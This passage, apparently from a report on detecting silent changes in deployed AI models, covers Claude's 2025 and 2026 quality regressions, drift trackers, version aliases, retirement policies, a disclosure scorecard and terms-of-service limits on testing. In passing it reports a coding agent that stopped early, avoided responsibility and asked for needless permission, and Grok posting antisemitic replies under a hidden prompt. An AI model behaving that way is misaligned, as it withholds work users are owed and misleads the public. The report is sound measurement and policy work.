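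A test of 1,100 questions, each with 100 tokens of prompt and 200 of answer, would cost about $3 per run at the prices used for logprob tracking. Running it daily would cost about $1,080 a year and, at a 5 per cent threshold, produce about 18 false alarms. The tester could instead run it once for a baseline and again after each alarm from a logprob monitor. At the field study's rate of 0.86 alarms a year, this would cost less than $6 a year and leave far fewer chances of a false alarm.

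A researcher who has been collecting a model's answers for months can split her data at the date of the alarm and check whether her conclusions hold both before and after it.

Because the probes miss some changes, the tester should also run the behavioural test on a schedule, even without an alarm. A monthly run would add about $36 a year and could catch a tightened classifier or a tendency to stop early, provided some questions test for refusals and some need long answers.

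## Claude's quality drops in 2025 and 2026

Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Anthropic investigated both times and found faults in its own systems. The 2025 faults were in the servers that run the models, so they affected API customers directly. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and Anthropic says its API worked normally throughout.

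### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in late August.

| Bug | Began | Fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
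| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

A routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

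The corrupted output came from misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The dropped tokens came from an older problem, a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic splits each model across many chips, and software combines their results to find the most likely next tokens. The models computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the top token was sometimes dropped. In the earlier tomato example, losing "Yes" would make the model answer "No" 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

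Engineers had worked around this problem at temperature zero in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in which a shortcut for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

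Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a release to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problems. The complaints were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with the change in load balancing.

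An outsider running a benchmark would hardly have done better. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 60 per cent when requests were misrouted. (Anthropic has not published the real difference.) With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for GPT-4, detecting that fall would take nearly a million questions per version. At the peak, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and detecting that would take about 2,600 questions, all sent within the peak hour. A low-cost monitor that sends one request an hour would at first have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

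Stray characters are much easier to detect, because English answers to ordinary questions almost never contain Thai. If one answer in 1,000 contained Thai, a tester who collected 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

A tester's results also depended on where they bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. A researcher who tested Claude through Amazon could therefore have reported in good faith that nothing was wrong.

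Anthropic told users about the problems in stages. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. Willison also remarks that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 fault began, Anthropic gave its dates in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September.

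### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the app appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, with much less delay on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now says the lower default was the wrong trade-off.

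The next change affected the model's access to its earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each request, so the model can see why it made past edits. After a period of inactivity, Anthropic's servers discard the intermediate results they store for a conversation. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour of inactivity, since the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway.

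A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current job could disappear. The agent kept working with less and less record of what it was doing and why, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored results to make requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

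Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

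The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had not caught it while using the product. Many staff used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The bug also affected only sessions that had been idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 idle sessions open when he wrote.

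### What users' own logs showed

Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's computer, which gave outsiders an unusual source of evidence. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip maker AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, she found that since February the agent had reasoned less, stopped early more often and begun editing files before reading enough of them. TechRadar reports that a script for detecting when the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission went from no detections in early March to about ten a day.

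Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of this in a reply copied to the forum Hacker News. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning, so local transcripts no longer contained it, and an analysis of those files could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less. Cherny said that hiding the text didn't affect the reasoning. He also named two changes that could have reduced the amount of reasoning: the lower default effort in March and a switch on 9 February to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think.

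His objection is a good reason to doubt direct measurements of reasoning made after the text disappeared. It doesn't explain why the logs still showed the agent editing files sooner and stopping early. But Laurenzo's logs come from one team, whose projects may also have changed, and she had no comparison group that kept the old settings.

The dates are a bigger problem for Anthropic's account. Laurenzo estimated that reasoning had already fallen by about 67 per cent in late February, before any of the three changes in the April post-mortem. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but the post-mortem doesn't list it as a cause. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that Cherny later conceded adaptive thinking sometimes allotted no reasoning to a turn. A commenter on Hacker News who claimed to have written the AMD report said the trouble continued with effort at its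 maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If so, neither the March default nor adaptive thinking explains that team's problems, and the memory bug could explain only those after 26 March.

Many critics suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes outages, tighter usage limits at peak hours and rapid growth in demand. *The Claude Code Nerf* adds that Laurenzo's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at API prices, more than 100 times the $400 a month she paid in subscriptions. This gives Anthropic a motive to economise, but it isn't evidence that the company secretly reduced quality under load. In both post-mortems, Anthropic denies ever doing so. It did knowingly accept slightly worse results when it lowered the default effort, so its claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only if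 Claude Code's default settings don't count.

Anthropic says it announced the lower effort in the changelog and in an in-app message, but *The Claude Code Nerf* says no release notes mentioned it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the seven-week gap between the first change and the explanation, during which many developers blamed themselves.

Some of the evidence against Anthropic was poor. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced on 12 April that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent. VentureBeat reports that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) describes an analyst who asked Claude itself and got the answer that Anthropic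 had reduced default thinking everywhere, including on its website. A model can't inspect the settings on the company's servers, so its answer adds no evidence beyond whatever online text it drew on.

### MarginLab's daily tracker

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of all AI developers, began testing Claude Code in response to the 2025 bugs. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it gives Claude Code 50 tasks each day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming problems, and records the share solved. MarginLab runs the app rather than calling the model through a test program, so changes to the app can affect the result.

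Fifty tasks a day leave a lot of room for luck. If the agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95 per cent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at one half and *n* at 50, this gives 13.9 percentage points, almost exactly MarginLab's daily threshold of 13.8. A true fall must be 2.80/1.96 times the threshold for the tracker to detect it 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier sample-size calculation.

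| Period | Tasks | MarginLab's threshold | True fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | about 20 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | about 7 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | about 3.3 points |

(The simple formula gives slightly wider margins of 5.2 and 2.6 points for the longer periods.) For a fall of 4 points, the number of tasks needed is

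$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times0.25}{0.04^2}=1{,}225$$

or about 25 days of testing. This assumes that MarginLab knows the normal success rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an equally long earlier period, each period needs about 2,450 tasks, or 49 days of testing before the change and 49 after it, to keep the same power.

The formula may overstate the noise if MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks. If the agent always solves 20 of them, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on the remaining ten, only those ten add noise, and the daily margin shrinks from 13.9 points to about 6. A tester can measure the actual noise by running the whole set several times in one day, but each run costs money. MarginLab's maker wrote on Hacker News that the daily figures were "not super useful" yet, and that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API. The tracker therefore ran on a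 $200 monthly subscription. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. At the same price per task, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a decline in the performance of Claude Code running Opus 4.5, and programmers argued over whether it was noise. An Anthropic engineer said the company had introduced a fault into Claude Code on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. The tracker runs 100 tasks in two days, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could have confirmed only a very large effect from that fault.

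In early April, as Laurenzo's analysis spread, the tracker's status for Opus 4.6 was "Nominal", meaning no significant drop. *The Claude Code Nerf* takes this as proof that success rates can look normal while an agent gets worse to work with. The agent may still solve the task, but only after more false starts and more corrections from the user. This is plausible and matches Anthropic's remark in 2025 that Claude recovers from isolated mistakes. But the tracker would probably have missed much of the trouble for simpler reasons.

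Medium effort was the default for 34 days, long enough for the tracker to run about 1,700 tasks. It had a fair chance of detecting a fall of 3 or 4 points, so the loss on these tasks was probably not much larger, provided the tracker's baseline predates 4 March. The memory bug needed a session that had been idle for an hour, which a benchmark that runs tasks one after another would not normally produce. The brevity instruction came after the "Nominal" reading and lasted four days. If its 3 per cent drop means three percentage points, the tracker would have needed about 44 days to detect it reliably.

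For a time, two people running the same version of Claude Code may also have had different default effort levels because of their subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, the changelog for 7 April listed a return to high effort for Team, Enterprise and API-key customers and for people using Claude through other cloud companies, but didn't mention individual subscribers. Anthropic's post-mortem gives the same date for the reversal without limiting it to those groups.

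The tracker *Did They Nerf Claude?* puts 50 difficult science questions to Claude models through Claude Code twice a day. Its operator removed 21 runs because of subscription limits or partial server failures. This keeps incomplete runs from lowering the score, but if answers also get worse during server failures, it removes some of the runs most useful for detecting a decline. AI Stupid Level (2026) uses a Page-Hinkley detector, which adds up shortfalls from the running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A small, lasting decline can trigger the alarm even if no single day looks unusual. On 13 November it reported no sustained decline for Claude Opus 5.

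### Why the app and the API need separate tests

Claude Code reaches the model through Anthropic's API, but it sends its own system prompt, effort level and conversation history. A researcher who called Opus 4.6 directly with fixed settings would have seen no change when Anthropic lowered the app's default effort or added the brevity instruction. Conversely, a test run through Claude Code would miss a change to the API's default effort, because the app sends an explicit effort value.

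The program around a model can greatly affect its score. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared GPT models in OpenAI's own coding app, Codex CLI, with the same models in a plain command-line program. The models scored higher in Codex, by 4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 25 per cent for GPT-5. A tester who wants to know whether an app has got worse should therefore run the same tasks through the app and the API on the same days. If only the app's score falls, the model is unlikely to be the cause. If both scores fall, the cause is probably something the app and the API share.

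Chauvin and colleagues describe three Grok incidents in 2025 that involved much cruder changes. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July, the account posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to the software around the model that had been live for 16 hours.

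People could notice these replies without a statistical test because Grok posted many of them in public. A monitor on xAI's API would have been little help, because API customers don't receive the prompt used on X. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. A researcher can send the same questions through the API with and without a suspicious line from the published prompt and measure the line's effect, much as Anthropic did with its brevity instruction. But she still can't confirm that the live product uses the published text.

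Software that runs on the user's own machine is easier to inspect. Malwarebytes (2026) reports that an independent developer took apart a copy of Claude Code and found a function that altered the line giving today's date to secretly encode where the user's traffic was going. Researchers can also keep their transcripts, as Laurenzo did, but they have to change a setting first because Claude Code deletes them after a few weeks by default.

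### Testing a chatbot in the browser

Most people use chatbots on a website or a phone, where an outsider can't read the server's code or control the settings. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, set out to learn whether health chatbots give different advice to different people, and whether they tell users what they want to hear. They invented patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive health into conversations. The paper reports the obstacles they met rather than results, and gives no count of how often each one stopped them.

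Their simple factual questions produced stable answers, which would have suggested no problem. Flattery emerged over several turns, as a user pushed back or expressed fear. A useful test might therefore simulate a patient who keeps playing down chest pain and check whether the chatbot eventually stops urging them to seek care. Bad answers are also hard to define, because advice can be accurate and still too reassuring. Using another language model to grade the answers saves time, but a model trained to be agreeable may rate agreeable answers too highly.

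Personalisation makes any difference hard to explain. A chatbot's answer might depend on the user's location, cookies, past conversations, saved memories, device or subscription, and companies don't disclose which of these matter. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not always reset a session to a clean starting point. Testing every combination of those six signals, with only two settings for each, would require 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, kinds of user. With 50 conversations for each kind, a tester would need 3,200 conversations, which would take about 267 hours by hand at five minutes each. Varying location alone would require only two kinds of user, but the tester would have to keep the other five signals constant without knowing how the company records them.

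Researchers who automate tests through a chat website run into its defences against bots, such as message limits, CAPTCHAs and checks that recognise devices by their technical details. The terms of service also restrict large-scale automated use, and the company can respond by closing accounts, blocking IP addresses or suing. Testing through the API avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out account memory, the website's routing and any safety filters specific to the product, which may be what the researcher wants to study.

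Chatbots also change during a study, often without a version identifier that a researcher could record. If she tests two groups of simulated patients in different weeks and they get different advice, she can't tell whether the chatbot treated them differently or the company updated it in between. Alternating between the groups throughout the study would expose both to any update, but she still wouldn't know which version either group had used.

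## Version names and the link to published safety tests

Unlike someone using a chatbot in a browser, an API customer can request a model by name and record the name the API returns. The name helps a tester only if it keeps referring to the same system. To rely on the provider's safety report, the tester also needs to know that the provider tested that system, not an earlier version or a different configuration.

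### Aliases and snapshots

DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' programs would keep working. The model changed about every two months on average, so a six-month study that always requested "deepseek-chat" would typically have covered three or four different models. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, which a tester could have used to split her data by date.

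OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07" identifies a single snapshot, whereas "gpt-5" is an alias. A date in the name suggests a fixed identifier, but some fixed identifiers have no date. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5" is an undated alias for a dated snapshot, but from the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic's undated names are themselves the fixed identifiers. Aliases and fixed identifiers are therefore easy to confuse. Abraham and Bucknall, for example, call "claude-sonnet-4-6" an alias in one passage but treat that generation's names as fixed in another.

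### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The two researchers built a scorecard to measure how much providers disclose about their models after release. It has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports, plus four more for hosts. They applied it to nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts.

One person did all the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Each score has a supporting link, access date and quotation, and there are more than 270 pieces of evidence in total. A co-author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

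OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37. Cohere got 22 out of 35, a slightly higher share, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta came last with 8, but its API was partly closed to new customers during the study, which limited what the rater could check. The totals are not very informative, because a provider can earn points for a long notice period without telling anyone which model it tested for safety. The individual answers show the problem better:

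| What the researchers looked for | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
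| A way for outsiders to check that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the provider's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but most entries announce new models and prices. The paper gives conflicting counts of how many of them report changes in the behaviour of existing models, with four in the text and three in the score beside it. Two flag changes that matter for safety. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

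Most of these companies test their models and publish the results. Six compare the safety of successive versions, and six compare the variants of one release. But readers can't match these results to the model they are calling. Six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service.

### From the GPT-5 system card to the API

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report, scores several variants of the model on different categories of harmful content. A tester who wants to check the scores for "gpt-5-thinking" will find a dated snapshot in the API named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't say whether this is the system OpenAI tested. It may well be, but "gpt-5-thinking" is the name of a model family, and OpenAI could change the system behind it.

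If an outside tester assumes that the model in the API is the one in the published safety tests and sends it a request, she still has to trust OpenAI about what is behind the name in the response. She also can't tell which content rules the tested system was supposed to follow, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and have their own revision history.

If an outside tester runs similar tests and gets a worse score than OpenAI's system card reports, she may have tested a different snapshot, OpenAI may have changed a filter, her prompts may have been harder, or the difference may be due to chance. A matching score wouldn't show that she tested the same version, since two versions can easily get the same score.

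Anthropic comes closest to solving the naming problem. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed API name. But some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't reproduce those scores because the API doesn't offer the versions that produced them.

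### What retirement does to replication

Even a perfectly labelled snapshot is useful for replication only while the provider still serves it. The three largest American providers handle retirement differently:

| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised ones; as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
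| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error code |
| Google, Gemini API | Advance notice of no stated length | Some fail, and others go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave six months' notice that the GPT-5 snapshot would shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. After the shutdown, testers can't check the system card through the standard API, even if they have guessed the right snapshot. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text snapshots on its list got only three months' notice before their shutdown on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI doesn't explain why on the page.

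Some developers hope that an alias will keep working after its dated snapshot is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one asks whether this will be true of "gpt-5-mini", and what the name will then point to. OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both names.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API in October 2025, so nobody can resend the 2024 election study's questions there to investigate the two unexplained shifts in the model's answers. Anthropic has also retired all five models named in its 2025 post-mortem. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models public again, so the loss may not be permanent.

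Sixty days is enough time to collect a baseline, which may cost only a few dollars. But the tester has to choose her questions before the model becomes unavailable, and the stored answers are little help if someone later thinks of a better question.

Providers can remove a setting before they retire the models that used it. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Earlier API versions still accept it for models older than Claude 4.7. A tester repeating an old experiment may therefore have to pin the API version as well as the model.

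### Retired names that still work

Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely and making its endpoint unavailable. In practice, Google often redirects requests for the old model to a new one. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, were being redirected to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Google gave a month's notice of that change. On 15 December, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time of Argon's launch in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

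Redirection keeps customers' software running, which many of them probably prefer to an error. For a tester it is worse than an error, because her script can keep collecting the replacement model's answers under the old name. Google announces these switches, as Together AI announced its Mistral redirect, but a tester who misses the notice may report drift in the old model. "gemini-3.7-flash" also looks like a fixed version name, and became an alias only when Google retired the model.

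Access can also narrow before a model is retired. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, though it said it had not deprecated them. A researcher new to those models could no longer replicate a colleague's study through the Gemini API.

The same model can have different retirement dates at different companies, or even within one company. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, and Cohere's Command R for 338 days after Cohere did. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's forum, a user reports that one Google page gave no shutdown date for the model and another gave 20 October 2026. Google's cloud service handles old names differently from the Gemini API, and a request to the cloud service for a retired model typically returns an error,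 according to Google's *model versions*.

If another service offers a model for some months longer, a tester can finish a study there. She should run the same questions on both services while both still offer the model. Otherwise, a difference between the two companies' systems could look like a change over time.

### What would connect a report to a served model

The easiest improvement is for developers to include the API identifier in the safety report. With one more line in the GPT-5 system card, testers would have known which snapshot to call. They would still have to trust that OpenAI tested that snapshot and serves it under that name, but OpenAI would have made a specific claim that could turn out to be false.

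A changelog of behaviour would help testers interpret their data. If Anthropic or OpenAI had recorded a change on 3 September 2024, the election researchers would have had an explanation for the jump they saw that day. But such a log can include only changes the provider knows about, and in 2025 Anthropic took weeks to find its own server bugs.

Disclosing quantization makes tests of open-weight models fairer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to state the numerical format it uses for each model. A tester who knows the format can run her reference copy in it, so the host won't fail merely because it stores the weights in fewer bits. She can also test whether the host uses the stated format, which the disclosure alone doesn't prove.

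Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one weight in the file changes. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes. An evaluator who recorded the hash can later verify that she requested the same version, which protects her against an alias that has moved without her noticing. Abraham and Bucknall go a little too far when they say she can verify that the served version is identical, bit for bit, to the one she tested, because she has to trust Replicate's machines to have loaded the version she requested.

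This difference earns no extra credit on the scorecard. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and five of those six don't disclose quantization. Those five must have received credit on the question about fixed identifiers or hashes, though only Replicate publishes hashes.

Longer access to retired snapshots would let testers repeat old experiments. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down. A provider could offer researchers a slower, cheaper version of this. If an old result then failed to repeat, a change in the surrounding software could still be the cause.

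None of these measures proves which model produced an answer. Hardware attestation comes much closer. The server's chip contains a secret key installed by the manufacturer, and it computes a hash of the software and weights that the server loads. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with its key and returns them. The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The customer then compares the hash with the one in the safety report.

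For this to work, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected part of the chip. Otherwise the provider could present a statement from one machine and answer from another. The hash also has to cover the system prompt and the classifiers, and someone has to record it during the safety tests. If an outside auditor records it, the customer no longer has to rely on the provider's word about which files were tested, but she still relies on the chip's manufacturer and the quality of the tests.

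Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer. The provider would publish a code that commits it to certain weights without revealing them, then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, so the method is still impractical for large models.

### When a change should require disclosure

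Rules about updates often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without saying what those are. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more definite triggers, designed to fit the EU AI Act:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
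| Drift | A large enough shift in the answers to a big set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, the computing budget or the tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have covered two of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026: the lower default effort in March and the brevity instruction in April. The server bugs of 2025 are harder to cover. A routine load-balancing change made one of them much worse, but a rule broad enough to include that change would also include a great many harmless ones, and the record could become too long to use.

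The capability and drift triggers need thresholds, and the researchers offer theirs only as illustrations. Chance variation would often set off a poorly chosen threshold. Suppose a provider must repeat its safety evaluation whenever accuracy moves by two points, and its model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. If the provider compares two runs of 500 fresh questions each, an unchanged model will cross the threshold more than 40 per cent of the time. With 6,500 questions per run, it will do so less than 1 per cent of the time. A workable rule would therefore need to specify the number of questions as well as the size of the change.

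Chishti, Oyinloye and Li face the same difficulty with a scheme in which customers write down what a model must do and test each update against those requirements before adopting it. One example rule requires every answer in the JSON data format to be valid. A model that breaks the format once in 1,000 answers on average would have a 63 per cent chance of failing a test of 1,000 prompts. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

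In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but it could have been chance, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and other prompts passed on some runs and failed on others. Customers who adopt the scheme also need the provider's cooperation, because they can postpone a new snapshot only while the old one is available, and they can't refuse a new classifier.

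Another objection is that providers would tune their models to do well on the reference questions while behaviour on other inputs changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a private set, and they accept that neither would fully solve this. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a fair comparison requires running both versions of the model on the new set. A provider can do that internally, but outsiders can do it only if the old snapshot is still available.

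Providers could also object on security grounds. If a company announces a change to its filter for questions about weapons, attackers learn when to try again, and a detailed description might show them what the filter misses. This is a good reason to withhold the details, at least until a fix is complete, but a weaker reason to withhold the date, because attackers can already detect a change by resending prompts that the filter used to block. A researcher comparing refusal rates across several months would need only a dated note that a classifier changed to know where to divide her data.

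## Terms of service, account suspensions and safe harbours

A researcher who resends blocked prompts to see whether a filter has changed has agreed to the company's terms of service, and the company can close her account if it thinks she has broken them. Most of these contracts restrict competition, reverse engineering and attempts to get past safeguards but don't mention testing, so testers have to work out which tests the restrictions cover.

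### What the contracts forbid

The agreement that covers OpenAI's API listed nine restrictions on customers in its May 2025 version. (ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows a revised version in effect since 1 January 2026.) None of the nine mentions benchmarking, but OpenAI does forbid several things that testers might want to do:

| Restriction | Tests it could affect |
|---|---|
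| Bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Jailbreaks and other attempts to get past a refusal |
| Reverse engineering | Attempts to uncover a hidden system prompt or the model's structure |
| Using outputs to develop competing AI models | Tests by a rival company that also uses the answers for training |
| Getting round rate limits or usage limits | Spreading a large test over several accounts |
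| Transferring API keys | Borrowing a colleague's key so that the provider doesn't recognise the tester |

The list explicitly bans bypassing safeguards and makes no exception for research. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. The researchers conclude that the terms rule out independent tests of how easily guardrails fail, however important those tests are.

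Content rules cause a similar problem. To find out how often a model agrees to write election misinformation, a tester has to ask it to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit using their models to spread misinformation. A tester who deletes the answers spreads nothing, so she may be within the rule, but an automated filter can't detect from her request that she will delete them.

The scope of a reverse-engineering clause is harder to judge. An older version of OpenAI's business terms named "model extraction or stealing attacks" as examples of reverse engineering. Counting refusals or recording logprobs that the API returns on request is nothing like those attacks, but trying to infer a model's weights from its answers would be much closer. Mistral's clause, which ConductAtlas quotes, forbids attempts to discover the "algorithms, weights, or systems" behind its products.

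The older OpenAI terms also allowed customers to build classifiers from the outputs, as long as they didn't distribute the classifiers. Some tests for model substitution, such as IRIS, depend on this kind of classifier. It would hardly compete with ChatGPT, but a researcher who wanted to be certain of complying could not have published it.

Clauses on competing products vary in scope. OpenAI's clause covers only AI models. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, bar customers from using the service to "build a competing product or service" or helping anyone else do so. xAI's business terms extend to products that are merely similar to its own. A university that measures refusal rates isn't building a product, so on a plain reading none of these clauses applies to it, but they are an obstacle for a researcher whose employer also trains models.

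Cohere's terms prohibit access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", according to Abraham and Bucknall. The hosting company Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Davidson and colleagues describe DeepSeek's list of prohibited uses as short and general. Google spreads its rules across terms for the Gemini API, terms for all its APIs and a policy on generative AI, so a tester may struggle to tell which apply.

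Chatbot websites have stricter rules on automation than APIs do. OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid them to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's consumer terms restrict automated access unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed it. A researcher who wants to automate a study of health advice in the ChatGPT app would therefore have to use the API, even if she wants to study the app itself.

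### The count of three in nine

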